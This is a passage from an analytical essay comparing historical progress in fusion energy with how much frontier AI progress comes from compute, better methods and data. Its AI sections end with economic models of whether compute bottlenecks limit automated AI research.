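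Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling about every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since. TFTR's plasma was hotter than ideal, so JET has the highest gain of any tokamak, about 0.6, which it reached in 1997 by producing 16 MW of fusion power from 26 MW of heating.

### What the laser record leaves out

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a fuel pellet to very high density for about a ten-billionth of a second. In December 2022 it became the first laboratory to get more fusion energy out of a target than the lasers delivered to it. In April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13.

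That gain leaves out the electricity needed to produce the laser light. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules per shot, so even the best shot released less than 3 per cent of the energy the lasers drew. A power station that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would need a gain of about 360 just to run lasers as inefficient as NIF's. If the lasers turned 10 per cent of their electricity into light, the gain needed would fall to 25. The station would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires at most a few times a day.

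### Predicting a bigger tokamak

Turbulence carries heat out of a tokamak in ways that are very hard to calculate, so designers rely on a formula fitted to earlier machines. The version behind ITER, an international project under construction in France, dates from the late 1990s and draws on about a dozen tokamaks. Leaving out the factors for the plasma's shape and fuel, it is

τ ∝ I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × R^1.97 / P^0.69

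I is the current in the plasma, B the magnetic field, R the radius of the doughnut and P the heating power. Doubling the heating power shortens the confinement time by 38 per cent, so the plasma holds only 24 per cent more heat. Doubling the radius makes the confinement time nearly four times as long if nothing else changes. This is a scaling law in the same sense as those for language models, and governments could see from it that they needed to buy a very large machine.

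ITER's planned confinement time is more than four times JET's 0.8 seconds, the longest that Wurzel and Hsu list for any tokamak. SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, needs a confinement time only about as long as JET's, but at ten times JET's density. Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak at MIT, reached that density but held its heat for just 0.054 seconds. Every value in SPARC's row therefore has a precedent, but no machine has combined them.

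The gain is very sensitive to such errors. By Lawson's balance, a machine designed for a gain of 10 reaches only 5.7 if its triple product is 20 per cent lower than planned, but a gain of 20 if it is 20 per cent higher. To reach a gain of 1, it needs only a quarter of the planned triple product. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) quotes the company's head of plasma physics as saying that SPARC's design allows for a gain above 10, so a gain of 1 is not extremely difficult. He has an interest in saying so, but the calculation above supports his claim.

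### Stronger magnets

A tokamak's fusion power depends even more steeply on its magnetic field. At reactor temperatures, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly as T², so fusion power per cubic metre is proportional to (nT)², the square of the plasma's pressure. Instabilities limit that pressure to a small fraction, β, of the magnetic pressure, which is proportional to B². Power per cubic metre is therefore proportional to β²B⁴, and doubling the field at the same β gives 16 times the power.

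ITER's magnets use niobium compounds, which stop superconducting in very strong fields, and its plasma will sit in a field of 5.3 tesla. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla. At the same β, SPARC would produce 28 times as much power per cubic metre as ITER. Its designers plan on a lower β, and the densities and temperatures in the table imply about 16 times as much. This higher power density lets them use a plasma with roughly a fortieth of ITER's volume.

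The stronger field comes from high-temperature superconducting tape. Two IBM physicists discovered this class of superconductor in 1986, and manufacturers then spent decades turning a brittle ceramic into long tapes for power cables and other equipment, which fusion researchers could then buy. In September Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest single order of tape, from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura. The company has raised about $4 billion in total, while ITER will probably cost more than €20 billion. An idea from outside fusion research greatly increased what a given sum could buy, and nobody could have predicted this from fusion's budget.

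The company still had to learn how to wind the tape into large magnets, which Shankland says was the reviewers' only serious doubt about SPARC. A prototype worked in 2021. By August 2026 this chief sub-problem had become a manufacturing job, and engineers had tested 13 of the main production magnets and found them practically identical.

In the same month, the company's chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). The company originally planned to demonstrate net energy by 2025 and now aims for 2027 (Fusion Energy Base, *Confinement Time*, 2026). ITER is further behind. Its engineers lowered the seventh of nine sections of the main chamber into place in November 2026 and expect to install the other two by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules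 in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). But Wurzel and Hsu don't expect ITER to reach its planned performance until 2039.

### Money or understanding?

Many fusion researchers blame the long wait for fusion power on a lack of money. In 1976, American planners projected a demonstration power station by about 1990 on their largest budget and possibly none ever on their smallest. Congress has spent less than that smallest budget in most years since. The history of the triple product supports the researchers' complaint, since it rose quickly while governments kept building larger tokamaks and levelled off when the building stopped. JET's later campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, were not attempts at a record gain. Fusion Energy Base argues that the money now arriving should have come around the turn of the millennium.

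The opposing view is that physicists first had to understand how plasmas become unstable and leak heat. In 1982 a German team found that a strongly heated plasma can suddenly switch to a state, called H-mode, in which it holds its heat about twice as long. Nobody had predicted this. ITER's design depends on H-mode, and halving the confinement time would cut its planned gain from 10 to 2.5. The planners of 1976 didn't know about H-mode, so the machines they had in mind would probably have performed worse than they expected.

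But the German team made this discovery by running a well-equipped tokamak, and more money might have brought it sooner. Engineers also didn't have to wait for a theory. ITER's designers used data from other machines to estimate how much heating H-mode requires, long before a model could reliably predict it. *Physicists Solve 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that physicists in Lausanne have only now produced such a model.

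NIF is better evidence for the importance of understanding. The laser was finished in 2009, and its scientists hoped to reach ignition by 2012 but needed ten more years. Between September 2013 and April 2025, the energy from their best shots rose about 600-fold, while the laser energy rose by only a sixth. Most of the improvement came from better targets and better-shaped pulses. It also came in jumps, including an eightfold rise between February and August 2021.

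The underfunding claim therefore looks weak for the 1970s and fairly strong for tokamaks after the late 1980s, when designers had H-mode and enough data to plan a machine like ITER. A funding surge at that point would probably have led years ago to a tokamak with a gain above 1. It might not have led to a power station, which requires solving other kinds of problems.

### From a hot plasma to a power station

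The table applies the test of a costed plan to the five main problems that remain.

| Problem | What engineers have shown | Is there a costed plan for a power station? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exhaust | Working systems on today's tokamaks | Partly, for short pulses or lower power |
| Tritium breeding | The nuclear reactions, but no complete system | No, but there are costed tests |
| Neutron damage | Some data, mostly from fission reactors | No, but there are costed tests |
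| Reliability | Nothing at the scale of a power station | No |
| Cost | Estimates from paper designs | No, because it depends on the other four |

Heat exhaust is the problem closest to having a planned solution. A tokamak steers escaping heat onto a narrow band of armoured wall, and engineers know several ways to spread it out. Stronger magnets make this harder because doubling the field sends up to 16 times as much power through a wall of the same size. SPARC largely avoids the problem of running continuously, because it will produce up to 140 MW in 10-second bursts (IET's *First component installed in commercial fusion plant ahead of 2027 energy generation*).

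Tritium is scarce because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years. A plant producing 1,000 MW of fusion power would use about 56 kilograms a year, and the world's civilian stock is probably around 30 kilograms. Each plant therefore has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so designers add a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons. Nobody has run a complete blanket on a fusion machine. UNITY-3, a test facility at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, will try liquid lithium and other materials, and Fusion Energy Base describes blankets as finally moving from "hand-waving rhetoric" to engineering.

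The same neutrons knock atoms out of place in the chamber's walls and leave helium inside the metal, which makes it brittle. Laboratories have no source intense enough to reproduce years of this damage. Europe is contributing to one, IFMIF-DONES, according to Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026). If a wall has to last five years and the source does damage at the same rate as a power station, each test takes five years. More money could pay for more sources and for testing more alloys at once, but it couldn't shorten each test, so if the first set of alloys fails, tests of the second set start five years late.

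Engineers can learn how reliable a fusion plant is only by running one for a long time. Reliability strongly affects the price of fusion electricity, because most of the cost will come from building the plant. Electricity from a plant that runs 40 per cent of the time has to sell for about twice as much as electricity from one that runs 80 per cent.

### More companies, the same problems

Private investors have put $14.2 billion into fusion since 2021, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026). Part of this has gone to companies that don't use tokamaks, so the field is pursuing many approaches in parallel. The Canadian company General Fusion, which compresses plasma with a lithium liner, announced in October 2026 that it had passed 1 keV (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026). Its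 next goal is 10 keV. Helion plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, and Pacific Fusion has begun building a test facility in New Mexico, according to *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026).

Published results from Zap Energy and TAE Technologies are far behind those of the old government tokamaks. In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, Zap's best triple product is about 1/660 of TFTR's, and TAE's is about 1/3,400. TAE nevertheless aims to open a 50 MW plant in 2031, though it has not yet chosen a site.

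Having many companies protects investors against the failure of one way of heating plasma. It gives much less protection against the failure of blankets or wall materials, because every company that burns deuterium and tritium needs both. TAE hopes to avoid tritium by using other fuels, which need hotter plasmas. It has an option to buy helium-3 from the Moon, but its supplier hasn't flown a mission there yet. Brute-force search isn't much help with walls either. Computers can try thousands of magnet shapes, but only years of neutron exposure will show whether a wall lasts.

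### How fast might costs fall?

A fusion plant that works may still lose money. A study by MIT researchers, including a co-founder of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, defines an "Economic Q", which must exceed 1 for a plant's lifetime revenue to cover the cost of building and running it. Engineers can estimate the building cost from a design's parts, using methods like those in *A costing framework for fusion power plants* (Woodruff, 2026). Later plants should be cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the learning rate, which in Wright's law is the percentage by which cost falls each time the number built doubles.

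Nobody can measure that rate before the first plants exist, as *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) points out. Researchers at ETH Zurich, led by Lingxi Tang, have estimated it using a survey of experts. *Too cheap to meter?* gives their range as 8 to 20 per cent, but press reports gave 2 to 8 per cent. The lower range fits better with their conclusion, in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, that costs will probably fall more slowly than earlier analysts assumed.

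At a learning rate of 2 per cent, the hundredth plant would be 13 per cent cheaper than the first. At 8 per cent it would be 43 per cent cheaper, and at 20 per cent, 77 per cent cheaper. Fission plants have had learning rates of 2 to 15 per cent in some countries, but elsewhere their costs have risen as companies built more of them. If fusion followed the worst of these records, subsidies for more plants of the same kind wouldn't make its electricity competitive, and engineers would have to find a cheaper design.

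## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from better methods

It is harder to tell whether inputs or ideas limit progress in frontier AI than in fusion power, where a forecaster can see what happened when governments stopped building larger machines. AI companies have kept spending more on computing while their researchers learned to get more out of it, so the two effects are hard to separate.

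### Measuring the gain from better methods

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a company used 10^25 operations last year to train a model that scores 70 per cent on some test. With this year's methods, its engineers can match that score using 2 × 10^24 operations, which is a fivefold gain in efficiency.

The company will probably want a stronger model rather than a cheaper one. If it trains the new model with 4 × 10^25 operations, last year's methods would have needed five times as many, or 2 × 10^26, to match it. Researchers call the larger figure *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Effective compute has risen 20-fold in a year because spending raised it fourfold and better methods raised it fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 54 per cent of the rise.

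In a survey for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on exam-style questions. Ho used the rise in scores with compute among other GPT models to calculate that methods had improved two- to fivefold a year.

### Estimates from 3 to 20 times a year

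Most researchers use one of two approaches. Some fit an equation that predicts a model's capability from its training compute and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models and found that the compute required to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues used more recent models and found a decline of about sixfold a year.

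Others pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Aaron Scher used this approach in 2025 to study how quickly developers can catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. His median estimate was that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and his overall guess was 20-fold. Catching up can be faster than leading because a follower can train a small model on a bigger model's answers, which is called distillation, while the leading company has no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute.

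| Estimate | Approach | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly a fitted equation | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Fitted equation | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Models of similar capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Models of similar capability | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
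| Ho, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose their training compute, and because models soon score close to the maximum on any one test. Comparing just two models can therefore give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve 244 million-fold in a year.

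Parker Whitfill criticised the fitted equations for assuming that all companies' methods are equally good on any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the equations attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If companies with little compute have the best methods, the equations overestimate it. Ho calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says that algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers found. But when Whitfill and two colleagues made an estimate, they still found a threefold improvement a year.

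Other evidence also suggests that methods improve severalfold each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A post quoted by Willison (2026) says that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, so the gain from methods was smaller than 2.5 times a year.

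Nearly all these figures describe *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement comes from work done after pretraining, but companies publish little about how much compute that work uses.

### Gains that grow with compute

Ho thinks AI methods now become about ten times more efficient each year but finds the figure hard to explain. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs are not very different.

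Part of the explanation may be *scale-dependent innovation*, meaning methods whose benefit grows with training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained a range of sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time.

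The transformer's advantage grew quickly with compute. Ho's survey, which seems to draw on an earlier version of the paper, puts it at 6.3 times with 10^15 operations and 26 times with 3 × 10^16. The paper's current version gives 7.9 and 29 times at two levels of loss. By contrast, as compute increased, transformers with the components introduced since 2017 improved at almost the same rate as those without them.

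Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | Apparently not |

These changes multiply to a factor of about 3,360. The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to the earlier scaling laws.

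The experiments were tiny and the extrapolation is very long. No model had more than 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs all used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the trend has to hold over another five orders of magnitude. A rough calculation from Ho's figures shows how much the estimate depends on the exponent. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose about fourfold while compute rose 30-fold, so it grew as compute to the power 0.42. If that continued up to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be about 14,000 times as efficient. With an exponent a quarter smaller, the advantage would be about 2,900 times, and with one a quarter larger, about 65,000 times. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between their exponents by a quarter, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the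 gap.

In a 2025 paper that Gundlach and colleagues build on, Sanderson and colleagues suggested that innovations are either compute-dependent or compute-independent. Changes to how a model tracks word order, for example, help modestly at any size. The classification of some methods is unsettled. Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts, uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues count this design as a constant twofold gain, though they say later ways of scaling it up may bring larger benefits in larger runs.

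This affects how to read any split between compute and methods. Suppose a company keeps the same transformer design for two years and increases its compute from 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 operations. Measured against an LSTM, its methods become four times more efficient, even though they haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

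A forecaster who relied on the first number would expect progress to continue if compute stopped growing, and would probably be disappointed. Davidson thinks AI companies mostly avoid this mistake in their own figures, because they probably compare each new method with the one they used a few months before. He is guessing about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data.

### How much comes from better data

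Better data may explain much of the progress that compute does not. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for this remainder. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add material that other models have written for the tasks they care about.

Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching to the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

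These gains overlap. If they were fully independent, a developer who changed both would need 44 times less compute, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, which comes to only 15 times over six years. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues' separate measurements of individual components implied a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain was 7.9 times. Multiplying published gains together therefore tends to overestimate progress.

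Clean text may also matter less for large models, because a small model wastes its limited capacity on bad text while a large one can learn almost everything. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web collections at 10^20 to 10^22 operations, in which most of the older collections were within a factor of three of each other. Patel and Han add that compute savings understate the benefit of the newer recipes, many of which were meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down.

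If data explains a large share of the gains, some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from a purchased input. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for their models. But a good way to filter data is an idea, and most of the datasets Patel and Han used were selected from the same scrape of the web. Developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text indefinitely. Text written by models might extend the stock, but Patel and Han did not test this.

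### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer.

On the same day, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which disclosed the company's pretraining losses since 2023. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the figures and his argument. Kaplan believes that most of the growth in capability in recent years has come from better methods. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using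 more than 10^26 operations in one run.

Training compute for notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year. A developer that used 10^25 operations in 2023 and kept up that pace would have reached about 7 × 10^26 by 2026. Anthropic evidently reached the frontier with much less. OpenAI had done so earlier with GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Scale-dependent innovation is therefore a weaker explanation for recent gains than for those before 2023. It may still have played a part, since McCandlish gave only an upper limit, and a company could have increased its compute ninefold, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 operations, while staying below that limit.

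Kaplan also used models with similar pretraining losses to show how much companies can improve a model after pretraining. The main method at that stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
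|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company can be compared in that column. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a forecast based only on pretraining would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

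Kaplan chose these cases to argue that pretraining loss shouldn't be the only shared measure used to limit how fast AI companies advance. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed it as a measure for this purpose. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes the other techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. The table is also compatible with that view, since the models with the highest scores also had the best pretraining of any Claude models listed.

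The cases also do not show that the gains came without compute, because reinforcement learning uses a good deal of it and neither company has said how much went into each model. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning scale?

In 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning would be a poor replacement for bigger pretraining runs. A model gets feedback on every piece of text it predicts during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of words and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord also concluded from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that it took about 100 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model reason ten times as long.

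Companies could afford this at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9 per cent to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord therefore expected the rapid gains to run out.

Capabilities did improve faster once companies turned to reinforcement learning. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures among models that reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without tools, showed no acceleration,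 perhaps because companies hadn't trained for it. Much of this speed-up came before Ord wrote, and he was predicting what would happen when reinforcement learning became expensive.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports him, because pretraining has become important again. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's pretraining measure, despite coming almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

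Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. But Anthropic's curve, measured separately, has a similar shape. It was flat from June 2024 to February 2025 and had fallen a long way by April 2026. The similarity makes a measurement error less likely, although it doesn't show what either company changed.

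Gains after pretraining have also continued. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the capability score rose by 4.7 points, though pretraining loss fell by only 0.002. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score rose by 4.8 points and loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much as before. So at least one recent improvement came mostly from something other than lower pretraining loss.

Companies don't publish what they spend on reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether it is still as inefficient as Ord calculated. His charts date from an early reasoning model. Ho cites later work in which better algorithms made the gains from reinforcement learning rise more steeply with compute, so the same gain may now take less compute.

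### What a large share for methods implies

AI researchers have been improving their methods several times faster than chip makers have improved their chips, so Kaplan's article doesn't show that AI is limited by ideas. Much of what the researchers found also depended on things they bought, such as filtered text, practice tasks and compute for experiments.

The split does help to estimate what a surge would achieve if companies spent it only on bigger training runs. Suppose a company quadruples the compute for its next model while its methods keep improving at their old rate. The extra compute has the same effect as 15 months of better methods if methods improve threefold a year, but only 9 months if they improve sixfold and 7 months if tenfold.

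That calculation leaves out any effect of the money on methods, and that effect could be larger. As with Moore's law, the historical data don't show how large it is, because spending rose while methods improved. Fast algorithmic progress could mean that good ideas take little money to find, or that companies were spending more and more to find them.

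## What limits the discovery of new AI methods

Whether an AI company can find new methods faster by spending more depends on which part of its research is slowest. Researchers repeatedly propose changes to how models are built or trained, write the code and test each change on a small model. If the results look good, they test it on larger models.

| Step | What it mainly uses | What money can buy |
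|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | Judgement | Experienced researchers, who are scarce |
| Write the code | Labour | Engineers and AI agents |
| Test on small models | A little experiment compute | Chips |
| Decide whether to continue | Judgement | Experienced researchers |
| Test on large models | A lot of experiment compute, and time | Chips, but each run still takes time |

*Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train the model a company releases. Researchers can't rely on small tests alone, because a method whose benefit grows with training compute may look useless on a small model.

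Suppose one research cycle takes 20 days, with 8 spent on coding, 4 on judgement and 8 on waiting for results. If AI agents write the code ten times as fast, the cycle still takes 12.8 days, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. The researcher can use the freed time to test several ideas at once, but that requires more compute. AI agents help less with judgement because current models are poor at assessing research proposals.

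Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that overall research output would have risen about 2.8 times, the square root of eight, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else.

That figure hardly depends on how well code substitutes for the rest of the work. If extra code were useless without an equal increase in everything else, researchers would have at most doubled the amount they wrote, however fast the agents were. But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because AI agents may write longer programs for the same job, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI had made code 1.8 times as long, the gain would be only about twofold. Kwa's central estimate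 is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his approach.

### Two models of labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a simple formula for the whole loop in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of finding methods = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour and experiment compute are measured relative to a starting level of one. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.55, or 3.5 times the speed. Four times the compute with the same labour gives 1.9 times the speed. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Across that range, ten times the labour gives 2 to 5 times the speed.

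In his formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A constant-elasticity model allows for a ceiling:

speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the model becomes Greenblatt's. If ρ is negative and compute stays at one, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed can never exceed 0.45^(1/ρ).

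| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 54 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Past data can't easily show which row is right, because the rows barely differ for small changes in labour or compute. Doubling labour gives 1.46 times the speed if ρ is zero and 1.38 times if it is −1. A funding surge that quadruples experiment compute without adding researchers would give 1.9 times the speed if ρ is zero, and still 1.5 times if it is −1.

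Greenblatt uses "labour" here to mean the speed at which every employee does everything, including thinking and holding meetings. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less than the same employees working ten times as fast, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. A company that spends its new money on hiring should therefore expect less than the table suggests. AI agents might let it buy speed instead.

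Greenblatt assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from new methods and one-third from bigger training runs. If employees work four times as fast, methods improve 2.15 times as fast and models about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace takes 5.3 times the labour. It would take 3.7 times with a labour exponent of 0.7, and 21 times with an exponent of 0.3.

Anthropic has used a more cautious figure. In April 2026 it reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, based on a staff survey, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Under Greenblatt's other assumptions, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubted both of Anthropic's numbers. He guessed that employees were working about 1.55 times as fast, and that a fortyfold gain would far more than double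 the pace.

### Will a shortage of compute slow research down?

The value of ρ matters most to the question of whether AI could improve itself without more hardware. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems would take over AI research and find better algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Epoch AI has objected that labour and machinery are poor substitutes for each other in much of the economy. One estimate puts their elasticity of substitution in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant automated researchers could speed it up only six- or sevenfold.

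In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research, because they come from periods when the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, and forecasters want to extend them over several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful.

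He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute. When better algorithms halve the compute that a model of a given ability requires, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level, so the supply of experiments grows even if nobody buys more chips.

Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though such experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against a hard limit but not against a soft one, because AI companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers may have made up for the scarcity.

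Davidson also finds a ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible in itself. When he asked AI researchers what they could do with abundant expert labour, their suggestions included designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and learning more from small ones. He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Much of this rests on judgement about a situation nobody has seen. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

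In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how well compute can substitute for labour in AI research, using data on staff and computing at a few leading AI companies. When they used total research compute, the two appeared to be good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, the two appeared to be complements, which would put a ceiling on progress if only one of them increased. The answer therefore depends on whether research needs experiments at the largest scale, which is the question that divides Davidson from the sceptics.

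### How much compute past inventions took

Published inventions give some idea of how large the experiments have to be. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett then added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

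A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so engineers could check that they worked without training a whole model, although a short test might need a lot of chips. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or on a machine with eight H100 chips.

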